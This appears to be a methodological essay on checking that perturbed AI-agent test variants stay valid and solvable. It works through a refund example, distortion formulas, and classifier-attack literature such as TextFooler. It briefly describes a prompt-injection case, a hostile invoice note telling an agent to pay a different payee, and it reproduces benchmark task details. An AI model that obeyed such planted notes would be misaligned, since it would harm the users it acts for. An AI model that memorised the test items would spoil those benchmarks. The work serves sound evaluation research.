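# Checking that perturbed agent tests keep their meaning and stay solvable

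## What a perturbation test measures and how a variant can be invalid

A perturbation test measures how well an AI agent copes with small changes to a task. The tester changes one thing about a task, such as the wording of the request, the name of a tool, the reliability of a service or the presence of a pop-up window, then runs the agent on both versions and compares how often it succeeds. When the success rate falls, testers usually conclude that the agent is brittle, meaning that it can do the task but fails more often because of a change that should not matter.

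Failure on a perturbed test shows that an agent is brittle only if the changed version is still the same task. A small edit can make a request ambiguous, remove the only means of carrying it out, or leave the scoring program checking for a result that is no longer correct. The agent then fails for reasons that have little to do with brittleness, but its score looks the same as a brittle agent's.

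### Agents, tasks and graders

An agent here is a language model that acts through software. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, which are functions with names and arguments. When the model writes a tool call, such as `get_order` with a customer's name, the harness runs the function and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This repeats until the model stops or reaches its limit on steps, time or text. The environment is everything the tools can read or change, such as a database, files, web pages or a calendar.

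Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The grader is the program, model or rubric that determines whether a run met those criteria. It should judge the outcome, not the agent's account of it. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. A state check is a grader that compares the final state of the environment with an expected state.

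*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task as four parts: a description in ordinary language, an initial state, a set of tools, and a verifier, which is a function that takes the initial and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A perturbation can alter the description, the state or the tools. Builders generally leave the verifier unchanged, but a perturbation can still make it wrong.

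### How a pair gives a score

A clean task is the original version, a variant is that task after one perturbation, and the two form a pair. If an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 clean tasks and 60 of their variants, the measured drop is 20 percentage points. Some testers divide the drop by the clean rate and report a relative loss, here 25%. Others report the share of clean successes that the agent kept, which *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents such as robots, calls Conditional Robustness. If the agent kept 55 of its 80 successes and also solved 5 variants whose clean versions it had failed, the share is 69%. This share depends on which clean tasks the agent solved, so testers need to report the plain success rate with it.

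Those five gains are not surprising, because a language model can act differently each time it attempts the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) found that an agent built on GPT-4o solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but had only about a 25% chance of solving the same task on all eight of eight attempts. A single pair in which the clean run succeeds and the variant fails is therefore very weak evidence that the perturbation caused the failure. The drop is meaningful only when measured over many pairs or repeated runs.

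Metamorphic testing, a technique for software whose correct output is hard to state, also infers a fault from a change in results. As Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, the tester runs a program on a source input and on a follow-up input made from it, then checks a relation between the two outputs. For example, if a program labels the sentence "The movie is good" as positive, it should give the same label when "excellent" replaces "good". If the relation doesn't hold, the program has a fault, because a correct program would satisfy it. If "long" replaced "good" instead, a changed label would not be evidence of a fault.

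For agents, the relation is usually that both versions should lead to the same end state. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, varies only the wording. It keeps the requested action, supporting evidence, names, numbers, dates and expected outcome fixed, so that "a difference in outcome cannot be a difference in task".

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with twelve variants of every task. On the variants, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 for professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 for tasks in everyday software. The paper attributes any difference in score between a task and its variant to the one component that was changed, because the same grader scores both. That claim is too strong for a single pair, since each model ran each version only once. The averages are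 much more reliable, provided the variants are valid.

Gupta reports that success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when he reworded requests and added distractions, and he interprets this as "real brittleness to paraphrasing". The drop is 14 episodes out of 160. Each of his twenty tasks accounts for eight episodes, so the whole drop could be explained if the changes made just two tasks impossible. The true drop is the one computed only on valid variants, so readers can't treat the measured drop as the true one until someone has checked the variants.

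### A refund and six changes to it

For example, an agent might handle returns for a shop. A customer writes, "Please refund the lamp I ordered in March to the card I paid with." The customer's only order from March contains a lamp for 40 euros and a kettle for 25. The agent can use `get_order`, which looks up a customer's orders and returns the items, prices and card, and `refund_item`, which refunds one item to a given card. After the run, a state check compares the shop's database with an expected one, in which the lamp has a single refund of 40 euros to the original card and nothing else has changed. The reference solution, a known way to complete the task, calls each tool once.

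The set-up follows τ-bench, where Yao and colleagues had a simulated customer talk to a shop agent and compared the final database with a single expected one. They found that the main difficulty was making sure each instruction led to only one possible database. If an instruction left out the payment method, the simulated customer might name different cards in different runs, which would change the final database. So they revised each instruction after watching an agent attempt it, until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. A careless edit to an instruction can make it ambiguous again.

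A rewording can drop a detail the agent needs. For example, "Please refund the item I ordered in March to the card I paid with" doesn't identify the item if the order contains both a lamp and a kettle. If the lamp is the right item, an agent that guesses the lamp passes and one that guesses the kettle fails, but neither result measures robustness. An agent that asks which item the user means acts sensibly, but it also fails unless someone answers. Xu and colleagues handle such deletions by requiring the agent to ask for the missing fact, which a simulated user then supplies. In one of their cases, the edit removed a company's valuation multiple from the notes of an earlier conversation. The correct answer was still 5,871.6 million dollars, and an agent could reach it by asking for the multiple.

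Suppose instead that the request stays the same and a second order is added to the database as a distraction. That order also happens to date from March and contain a lamp. Refunding either lamp would satisfy the request, but the expected database marks only one as refunded. The request and grader are unchanged, so comparing the original and perturbed texts would not reveal the problem.

In another variant, the builder removes `refund_item`. No sequence of calls can now reach the expected state, so an agent that correctly tells the customer this scores zero. Some benchmarks include unsolvable variants deliberately. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs feasible tasks with variants that lack a prerequisite or a supported operation, and stores the response the agent should give instead of completing the request. Such variants legitimately test whether an agent recognises that it cannot proceed,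 but they need a different grader, and failing them is not evidence that the agent is brittle on the original task.

The most troublesome of the six is a timeout that arrives after the tool has already acted. `refund_item` pays out the 40 euros and then returns an error instead of a confirmation. An agent that retries pays twice, and the state check marks it wrong. Whether this is fair depends on whether the agent could have found out about the first refund. If `get_order` also lists refunds, a careful agent checks it, sees the refund, and stops. If no tool shows refunds, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through and has to guess. The expected database can also be wrong. A builder might regenerate it with a script that retries on errors, so that it contains two refunds and the grader fails the careful agent. Gupta avoids the problem for the faults he classes as recoverable. His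 injector returns the error message without running the tool, so a retry is safe.

Renaming `refund_item` to `issue_refund` is harmless to the agent if the tool list shows the new name, because the agent reads the list on every run, though a saved script that calls the old name will break. If the list still shows the old name but the server accepts only the new one, the agent has to discover the real interface by trial. Xu and colleagues include mismatches like this among their perturbations.

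In the last variant, the first call to `refund_item` returns "service unavailable" and does nothing. The second call works, so the agent needs one more step than before.

### Four conditions, and exposure

A variant is valid if it has the same goal as the clean task, one well-defined correct outcome, a way to reach that outcome within the budget, and a grader that still judges correctly. The six refund variants meet or fail these conditions as follows.

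| Variant | Condition it breaks | What it needs to be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Request no longer identifies the item | One determinate outcome | A simulated customer who answers the agent's question |
| Second March order with a lamp | One determinate outcome, and with it the grader | An added order from another month, or without a lamp |
| `refund_item` removed | Feasible path | Another approved tool that can make the refund |
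| Timeout after the refund has gone through | Feasible path, if no tool shows refunds; grader, if the expected database has two | A way to look up refunds, and an expected database with one |
| `refund_item` renamed | None | The new name in the tool list |
| Error on the first call only | None | Budget for one more call |

No two published lists of conditions for a valid variant are the same. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions: the variant is well formed, the rules of the evaluation permit the edit, the facts that define the task are unchanged, and an agent can still complete it. In the paper's example, an agent must pay an invoice to payee A. Adding a hostile note to the invoice that tells the agent to pay B leaves the task intact, because A is still the correct payee. Changing the invoice's trusted payee to B is a tiny edit, but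 it creates a different task. Disabling the usual payment route changes only the plan, as long as an approved backup remains.

Xu and colleagues require that a variant change only one component, keep the original goal, leave a successful path and still run. The rules that restrict which edits are allowed and limit them to one component are there for a different reason, to let the tester identify which change caused a drop in performance. A variant that breaks these two rules may still be a fair task.

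*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) comes closest to the four conditions above. It requires that a perturbation not change the goal, the agent's ability to reach the correct evidence within the same interaction budget, the true outcome of any execution, or the meaning of the scoring. Listing scoring separately seems right, because graders fail in ways that a review of the request will miss. Anthropic describes a case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location. An agent can then fail through no fault of its own. A perturbation that removes a file path from the instructions creates the same fault in a previously sound task.

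Each run, as distinct from the variant, must also meet an exposure condition: the perturbation must have reached the agent. If an error is set to occur on the third tool call and the agent finishes the refund in two, the agent never encounters the error, so its success is not evidence of how it handles errors. Shahriyar and colleagues count a run as exposed when the tool messages shown to the model contain the inserted text, and they record this separately from validity. Unexposed runs make an agent look more robust than it is, while unsolvable variants make it look less robust.

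### Harder is not the same as invalid

A perturbation that makes nothing harder is a poor test. The first-call error requires the agent to persist, and an agent that apologises to the customer after one failed call has shown a real weakness. Some of Xu and colleagues' variants also add difficulty fairly, by prepending at least 300 words of plausible backstory to a request while keeping every fact that the solution needs. The agent has to read past the backstory, but the task still has one right answer, and the agent can still reach it.

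A valid variant can be solved and has a single correct end state. Its difficulty depends on how likely an agent is to find the solution. A perturbation that would otherwise only make the task harder can make it invalid if the budget is too small. For example, if the harness allows the shop agent exactly two tool calls, which is enough for the reference solution, the first-call error makes the refund impossible because it now takes three.

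A task is solvable if some agent could complete it with only the information, tools and budget that the tested agent has. If testers discarded every variant that their own agent failed, they would also remove the performance drop they are trying to measure. The limit on resources matters because an engineer who fixes the refund by editing the database directly has not shown that an agent without that access could do it.

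Recent benchmarks generally accept these requirements and say they meet them. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states as a design principle that noise should make tasks harder but not unsolvable, so that failures reflect the agent's fragility. It reports an average fall in accuracy of 20.8% across 24 models. Its noise includes failing tools and ambiguous or contradictory user instructions, and among the user-side perturbations, contradictory instructions lowered accuracy the most. If a customer asks for a refund to their card and later asks for store credit, the task has one correct outcome only if the shop's rules or the rest of the conversation settle which request stands. The paper's formula for generating noise includes a solvability indicator that must equal 1, and how much of the 20.8% fall can be attributed to the agents depends on how that value was established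 for each variant.

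## How invalid variants distort the measured drop

An impossible variant counts as a failure for every agent that attempts it, so it adds to the measured drop whether or not the agent is brittle. Four numbers determine how much it adds. Let p be an agent's success rate on clean tasks, q its success rate on valid variants, u its success rate on invalid variants, and v the share of variants that are invalid. The tester sees only the success rate on all variants together, which is (1 − v)q + vu. The measured drop is therefore

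p − (1 − v)q − vu = (p − q) + v(q − u).

The term p − q is the true drop, and v(q − u) is the error.

Suppose the shop agent solves 80% of clean tasks and 75% of valid variants, and one variant in ten is impossible because the builder removed the refund tool. The agent fails every impossible variant, so u is 0 and its success rate on all variants is 0.9 × 75%, or 67.5%. The tester reports a drop of 12.5 points when the true drop is 5 points.

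### Strong agents lose more points

A weaker agent that solves 40% of clean tasks and 35% of valid variants also has a true drop of 5 points. It solves 31.5% of the same set of variants, so its measured drop is 8.5 points. The error is smaller than the strong agent's because an impossible variant lowers an agent's success rate only if the agent would otherwise have solved it. The strong agent would have solved three quarters of those variants, compared with about a third for the weaker agent.

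This can rank agents in the wrong order. In the table, agent C is more brittle than agent A, but A has the larger measured drop.

| Agent | Clean tasks | Valid variants | True drop | All variants (10% impossible) | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 67.5% | 12.5 points |
| B | 40% | 35% | 5 points | 31.5% | 8.5 points |
| C | 40% | 33% | 7 points | 29.7% | 10.3 points |

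Relative loss ranks the agents more reliably. When u is 0, a true relative loss r is measured as v + (1 − v)r. This figure is too high for every agent but preserves the order of their true losses. A's measured relative loss is 16%, B's is 21% and C's is 26%.

Invalid variants are certain to preserve the ranking of agents only if u, the pass rate on those variants, is the same for every agent, and it may differ. When nobody answers questions about the ambiguous refund request, an agent that guesses between the lamp and the kettle passes half the time, while an agent that asks always fails. If a tenth of the variants are like this, an agent that asks and solves 75% of valid variants scores 67.5% overall. An agent that guesses and solves only 72% of valid variants scores 69.8%, so the careless agent ranks higher.

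Relative loss also gives a quick check on a published result. If u is 0, the measured relative loss equals the share of variants that would have to be impossible to explain the whole drop without any brittleness. That share is about 22% for the professional tasks in AgentPerturb and about 26% for the everyday software tasks. These figures are rough because the benchmark reports average scores, but many variants would have to be impossible to explain either drop. For Gupta's much smaller drop, the share is only 9%.

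### Correcting the measured drop

If m is the success rate on all variants, rearranging the formula gives

q = (m − vu) / (1 − v).

With m = 67.5%, v = 10% and u = 0, this returns the correct 75%. The tester has to estimate v by auditing a sample of variants, and the result is sensitive to that estimate. An estimate of 5% would give a corrected drop of about 9 points, and an estimate of 15% would give a drop of less than 1 point.

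The correction also assumes that invalid variants are equally common among easy and hard base tasks. Suppose the agent solves 80 of 100 clean tasks, and all ten invalid variants come from tasks it solves. Its clean success rate on the other 90 tasks is 77.8%. If the true drop on those tasks is 5 points, q is 72.8%, and subtracting it from the overall clean rate of 80% gives a drop of 7.2 points. If all ten instead come from tasks the agent fails, its clean rate on the other 90 is 88.9%. With the same 5-point drop, q is 83.9%, so the perturbation appears to raise the success rate by 3.9 points.

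The second case is probably more common. Long tasks tend to be hard, and they depend on more details, so an edit has more chances to break them. A tester who knows which variants are invalid can avoid the problem by removing each one along with its base task, so that p and q cover the same base tasks.

### Variants that are too easy

An invalid variant can also be easier than it should be. A paraphrase of the refund request might mention the price and the order number, which the agent was supposed to look up. Or a builder who has added a second March lamp might loosen the state check to accept any refund of 40 euros, and an agent would then pass even if it refunded the wrong customer. In both cases u can be higher than q, which makes the error negative.

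If an agent solves 80% of clean tasks and 55% of valid variants, its true drop is 25 points. If a tenth of the variants reveal the answer and the agent passes all of them, the measured drop is 20.5 points. This error is larger for weak agents, because they would have failed more of those variants had they been valid.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If an agent solves 75% of valid variants, making 10% of all variants impossible adds 7.5 points to the measured drop, and making another 30% trivially easy removes 7.5 points. The reported drop would then be right even though 40% of the variants were invalid, so a plausible average is poor evidence that the variants are sound.

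### Attacked images

Image classification had this problem long before agent testing did. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a model answer wrongly. For images, the attack can change each pixel only slightly, and testers score the model against the image's original label. The label serves as the grader, and the score is fair only if the image still shows the same thing.

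Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Their best model classified 93.68% of the clean test images correctly and 73.71% of the attacked ones. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. Of these, 39% seemed to show a different class clearly enough that most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

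The 727 images are 28% of the model's failures but only 7.3% of the 10,000 test images. The paper also estimates that the label no longer fits roughly 10% of the images, but that figure is the human judges' average error rate, which includes mistakes on valid images. When the researchers removed the 727 images, the model's accuracy rose to 79.49%, the value the correction formula gives for v = 7.27% and u = 0. The drop from the overall clean accuracy is then 14.2 points instead of 20.0.

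That audit was small, and the judges worked on the project. It also covered only the model's failures, so u is 0 by construction, and any invalid image that the model labeled "correctly" stayed in the test.

The grader is sometimes more at fault than the perturbation. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with one official label each. They showed crowd workers each attacked image and asked whether the model's answer was relevant to it. Accepting answers that at least four of five workers endorsed lowered the error rate on attacked images from 92.04% to 76.78%. Many photographs contain several objects, so a model can name something in the picture and still be marked wrong.

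The clean images had the same fault, and the classifier's error on them fell from 22.69% to 9.47% under the same rule. The gap in error between clean and attacked images therefore fell only from about 69 points to about 67. This comparison is rough because the attacked images in the human study came from only 20 classes. A grader that is equally wrong on both halves of a pair distorts the success rates much more than the drop. It becomes a serious problem for a perturbation test when the perturbation makes the grader less accurate.

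### Word swaps in text

Attacks on text classifiers had a bigger problem, because a changed word is always visible. Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced the TextFooler attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It finds the words that matter most to a classifier and swaps them for words with similar meanings until the classifier's answer changes. They claimed that the attack preserved meaning and grammar, and that people still classified the texts correctly.

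Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. In one of their examples, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the test counted the classifier's change from positive to negative as an error. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning of a text. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the 4 ("agree") they had set as the minimum. They think earlier studies got higher ratings because those studies asked whether two texts were "similar", and people may say yes to that for any two texts that differ by only a few words.

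They then used human ratings to set stricter limits on how far a new word or sentence could be from the original, and added a grammar checker. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate against BERT, a widely used language model at the time, fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8% across five datasets. The fall of more than 70 points is an upper bound on the distortion, because strict limits also block some harmless swaps.

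Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust!* that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid, the most extreme figure in this literature. For each of four attacks, they asked people to rate 100 word swaps in context, and accepted a swap if its average rating was above 5 on a 7-point scale. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps passed. For BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose the replacement words, 3% did. An attack usually swaps several words, and they counted it as valid only if every swap was acceptable. If 24% of swaps are acceptable, a text with two swaps has about a 6% chance of being valid. They averaged over the number of swaps that each attack made to get their estimate.

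Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in TextFooler's check. It compared each new version of a sentence with the previous version, so a series of small permitted changes could take the text far from the original. When they compared every version with the original, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. An agent's task could drift in the same way if someone perturbs it in several steps and compares the result only with the previous version.

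The 96% to 99% estimate is probably too high for judging a classifier. It requires every swap to preserve meaning, but scoring a classifier only requires the correct label to stay the same. Changing "terrific" to "decent" in a review alters its meaning but leaves it positive. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested the label itself with 378 people, who gave the correct label to 71.86% of attacked texts and 88.78% of originals. For five of the nine attacks, people mislabelled more than a quarter of the texts. For the other four, they did about as well as on the originals. So the perturbation made the label unclear in perhaps one text in six, which is still enough to distort a result badly. The two estimates differ mainly because one requires the meaning to stay the same and the other only the label, so a validity rate means little unless the paper states which of these the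 judges had to check.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark from attacked texts after filtering out the bad ones. According to the abstract, around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the body of the paper supports a lower figure. Automatic filters first removed about 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed with each other and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label, so human review removed between 50% and 70% of the examples that reached it.

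The six standard models tested still scored 32 to 52 points lower on average on the surviving examples than on the ordinary benchmark, so removing invalid texts did not remove the brittleness. But the filters had kept only texts that fooled several models, so the size of that drop reflects a deliberately difficult selection. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote the word swaps themselves. They fooled the classifier in 49% of attempts, even when told to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. Some of them may not have done so, but the result suggests that valid attacks are more common than the automatic attacks under Morris's strict limits would imply.

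These invalid shares are high partly because an attack tries edits until the model's answer changes. An edit that changes the correct answer is an easy way to achieve that, so the search favours invalid variants.

### False alarms with newer language models

The problem also occurs when tests of large language models don't search for failures. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 561,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations, most of which require the output to stay the same. On average, 18% of tests reported a failure. The researchers examined 937 of these failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults.

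If the sample is typical, false alarms make up about 7% of all the tests (38% of 18%). *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) attributes them to several causes: a misspelling or paraphrase may change the meaning, two different outputs may both be acceptable, or the program that compares outputs may misjudge whether they match. The first is a fault in the edit, and the other two are faults in the grader. The researchers examined reported failures, so the 62% figure does not show how many tests passed for the wrong reason.

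Terragni recommends that teams run these tests whenever a model or prompt changes and watch for a rise in the failure rate, accepting some unavoidable false alarms. That works if the false alarms stay roughly constant, but under the formula they can grow as the model improves. If 10% of variants are impossible, they add 3.5 points to the measured drop for a model that solves 35% of valid variants, and 7.5 points after an upgrade raises that rate to 75%. A team could see a larger measured drop and wrongly conclude that the better model was more brittle.

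Some studies include changes that their own authors consider doubtful. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight forms, including a paraphrase and an unchanged copy. Another form adds contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions. The researchers describe it as a control that doesn't strictly preserve meaning, but they include it in the definition of their main robustness average. For gpt-oss-120b, this form accounts for more than a third of the average change in score. The researchers validated the variants by hand but don't report how many failed. The models used no tools, despite the word "Agentic" in the title.

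### The river-crossing dispute

The best-known argument over unsolvable test items concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and used a simulator to check each move. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of one actor and one agent must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models' success rate fell to zero as the puzzles grew, and the paper interpreted this as a collapse in reasoning.

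In his reply *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that the larger river puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in the three-person boat the Apple researchers used. Every model scored zero on those puzzles, as any solver would have. He also argued that the longest solutions to another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, didn't fit within the models' output limits, which would break the condition that a task be feasible within its budget.

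The Apple researchers' case doesn't depend entirely on those puzzles. They reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. They also found that models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles even with output budget left. If a model already fails almost every solvable puzzle, q and the error v(q − u) are both close to 0, so adding impossible puzzles barely changes the average.

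The impossible puzzles did distort the claim about size. A zero on an impossible puzzle with ten pairs gives no information about the model, though it looks like the end of a trend. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test using only solvable versions and reported that models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, which lets one pair stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The solution is long but repetitive, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The critics were right about the invalid items, but the failure on three pairs still needs an explanation.

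### What is missing for agents

Nobody appears to have published a study of tool-using agents like the CIFAR-10 one, in which researchers identified the invalid variants, removed them and recomputed the drop. Terragni lists metamorphic relations for agents as an open problem. Without such a study, v and u are unknown for most agent benchmarks, and the figures for text attacks are a poor substitute. Many agent perturbations come from a fixed rule or a single rewrite, with no search for failures, which should make invalid variants rarer. But an agent's task has more parts that can break than a film review does, including the database, the tools, the budget and the grader. A builder who generates many variants and keeps those that make models fail brings back the selection effect that made the text attacks so unreliable.

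## Stating what each kind of change must leave unchanged

Builders can avoid much of this distortion by writing down a task's invariants before they generate any variants. For the refund task, the invariants are the item to refund, the amount, the card, and the requirement that the rest of the shop's database stay unchanged. Judging a variant fairly is harder after agents have failed it, because the result gives the builder a reason to keep or drop it.

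### The same final state, not the same wording

Two requests can share almost every word and still ask for different things, and two agents can carry out the same request by different steps. Gupta therefore defines equivalence by the state in which a task ends. His "action metamorphic relation" consists of two functions, φ and ψ. φ turns one task description into another, and ψ specifies how the correct final state should change as a result. In most cases ψ is the identity, which means that the correct final state should not change at all. If S₀ is the starting state, S the final state after the original request and S′ the final state after the altered one, the relation then requires

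v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀),

where v is the verifier.

Gupta lists nine changes that should satisfy this relation, including synonyms, paraphrases, reordered constraints, distracting information, a correction partway through the request, and a relative date such as "tomorrow" in place of a calendar date.

The equation compares verdicts, not states. An agent satisfies it by failing both versions, or by passing both but leaving the database in different states. The builder still has to specify the correct final state and make sure the verifier accepts every state that meets the specification and no others.

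One of Gupta's scheduling tasks asks the agent to book a meeting about "Review" on 1 January 2026 at 09:00. The expected calendar contains one entry, "Review", at that time. Writing the date differently or replacing "book" with "schedule" doesn't affect the entry. Replacing "Review" with "Assessment" changes the correct title, so an agent that follows the new request will fail unless ψ also changes the title in the expected calendar. A looser paraphrase such as "Set up a review meeting" allows two sensible titles, "Review" and "Review meeting". The builder can restore the exact title in quotation marks or have the grader accept either one.

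The meaning of a relative date depends on the current date. "Tomorrow" means 15 January only if the environment sets the agent's current date to 14 January. If the harness uses the real date, the variant is correct on only one day of the year. The meaning of a correction depends on its order. If the original task says 09:00, "at 10:00, sorry, 09:00" keeps the task the same, but reversing the two times changes it.

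Side effects cause the opposite problem, because the verifier can miss a difference that matters. In Gupta's travel task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The verifier checks that the cheaper of the two flights has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name, so an agent that books both passes. If a distracting sentence makes agents more likely to book both, the verdicts stay the same and the test misses a real failure.

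Comparing the whole database would catch the extra booking, but it could also fail an agent for harmless differences, such as a log entry or a temporary hold, so the builder needs to list the fields that may differ. Some effects, such as an email to the customer, never reach the database, so the harness has to record them separately.

The relation also assumes that both runs start from the same state. When a perturbation adds records, the starting states differ, and the correct final state becomes the original run's correct final state plus the unchanged new records.

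### Invariants for seven kinds of change

The table applies this to the shop. In each row, the forbidden edit is about as small as the permitted one.

| Kind of change | Invariant | Permitted edit | Forbidden edit that looks similar | Symptom of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | Every detail that determines the result | "the lamp I ordered in March" becomes "the lamp from my March order" | It becomes "the lamp from my recent order" | Agents choose different orders or ask which one |
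| Irrelevant addition | The set of things the customer wants done | "I'm moving house this week" | "The kettle was a disappointment too" | Agents refund the kettle or ask about it |
| Altered tool name or description | What the tool does, and a true description of it | "Refunds one item" becomes "Returns the price of one item" | It becomes "Refunds an order" | Agents give an order number where the tool needs an item |
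| Tool fault | The correct final state, and a reasonable way to reach it | "Service unavailable" on the first call | "Card closed" on the first call | Careful agents stop and report, and fail |
| Interface change | The available actions and their effects | A pop-up with a working close button | A pop-up whose close button clears the refund form | Agents take the right steps and end in the wrong state |
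| Added or altered data | The records that satisfy the request, and their values | A lamp order from May | A new price of 45 euros for the March lamp | Every agent refunds 45 euros and fails |
| Removed information | Some way to recover the missing fact | Dropping "in March" when the customer has bought one lamp | Dropping "in March" when the customer has bought two | Agents ask which lamp, and fail |

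Names and numbers are the easiest details to damage when rewording a request, because the agent often copies them into a tool call. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 22 perturbation types for tool-calling models, used a language model to add typing errors and instructed it to leave proper nouns alone. In one hospital booking, the model still changed the patient's name to "Jonh" and the doctor's to "Dr. Smmith". An agent could sensibly correct the spelling or copy it, but the grader compares the arguments with a fixed answer and can accept only one spelling.

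Added text is irrelevant only if it gives the agent nothing to do and no rule to follow. Xu and colleagues illustrate their "redundant" edits with a coding task. One edit appends an earlier request to deploy the software, and another leaves an obsolete review procedure next to the current one. If the text doesn't make clear that the deployment is over, an agent may reasonably deploy. If nothing marks the old procedure as obsolete, the agent has two sets of rules and no basis for choosing between them. Their instructions for padding a conversation are safer because they call for side topics the speakers have already resolved.

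Changing a single term can make a tool description false. One of Zhou and colleagues' paraphrases changed a parameter's description from "standard deviation" to "variance measure". A standard deviation of 2 corresponds to a variance of 4, so an agent that follows the new description will pass the wrong number.

Xu and colleagues deliberately make tool descriptions false. One variant claims that a file-reading tool works only on certain file types, although it still reads the others. They compared 67 tool edits on one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewritten descriptions lowered its success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a nonexistent tool by 4.3. They explain that a false description triggers no error, so the agent gets no signal that something is wrong. Yet they require that an agent be able to detect or repair any incorrect edit during the run. With a false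 description like this one, it can do so only by trying a call that the documentation rules out, so some of the loss may come from agents that sensibly trusted the documentation. The samples are very small, and the 21.1 points are a net loss of four successes in 19 variants, while the other two figures are a net loss of one each.

Two faults can look alike but call for different behaviour. Gupta distinguishes a soft rate limit, where a later retry works, from a hard one, where the provider has suspended the account. After a hard limit, the agent should report the problem, so a grader that expects a finished booking is wrong. He included hard limits only in a heavier mix of faults, which he did not run. The mix he did run includes stale data, which is harder to judge. If a flight search returns yesterday's prices, an agent may book the flight that looked cheapest and fail the test. Failing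 the agent for this is fair only if another tool shows the current price.

For agents that work through a screen, an interface change such as moving the refund button keeps the task the same as long as the button still does what its label describes. The builder should also check how the grader detects the result. If the grader looks for a confirmation message in one part of the page and the new layout puts it elsewhere, every agent will fail, including those that made the refund.

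Editing the data can break a task even when the request stays the same. In the flight example, adding a third flight at 400 doesn't change the answer, but adding one at 300 creates a tie. Raising the cheaper flight's price to 600, or setting its free seats to zero, makes the other flight the correct answer.

### Sorting 22 perturbation types

Zhou and colleagues applied their 22 types to 199 single-request tasks from five existing tool-calling benchmarks, which gave 3,522 variants, and tested 21 models. Their grader compares the tool name and arguments in the model's call with those in an expected call. They group the types by where the noise enters: the text the model reads, the list of tools, the information that guides the choice of tool, or the result of running it. The table instead groups them by whether the originally expected call is still the right one, which is more useful for judging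 validity. It also gives the accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI model that solved 71% of the clean tasks.

| Change | Number of types | Is the original call still right? | o4-mini's accuracy, by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, or paraphrases of the request or tool documentation | 4 | Yes, if the new text is accurate | 62–72% |
| Extra tools with the same name or a related purpose | 6 | Yes, if no added tool can do the job | 52–59% |
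| Timeout, server error or malformed response on the first call | 3 | Yes, a retry is reasonable | 61–67% |
| Rate limit, rejected credentials or schema error on the first call | 3 | Doubtful | 7–52% |
| A preference for a cheap or fast tool, plus a rival tool | 4 | Yes, but the request has a new requirement | 55–61% |
| A rival tool with an abbreviated name becomes the expected answer | 2 | No | 10–11% |

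The last row shows the clearest breach. The user asks, "What is the capital of Brazil?", and the expected call on the clean task is `country_info.capital`. The variant adds a tool called `cou_info.cap` and makes it the expected call, but keeps the original tool on the list. A model that calls the original tool scores zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to a bias towards familiar names, because only the description identifies the new tool as the intended one. But the user's question gives no reason to prefer the new tool, and either one should return the capital.

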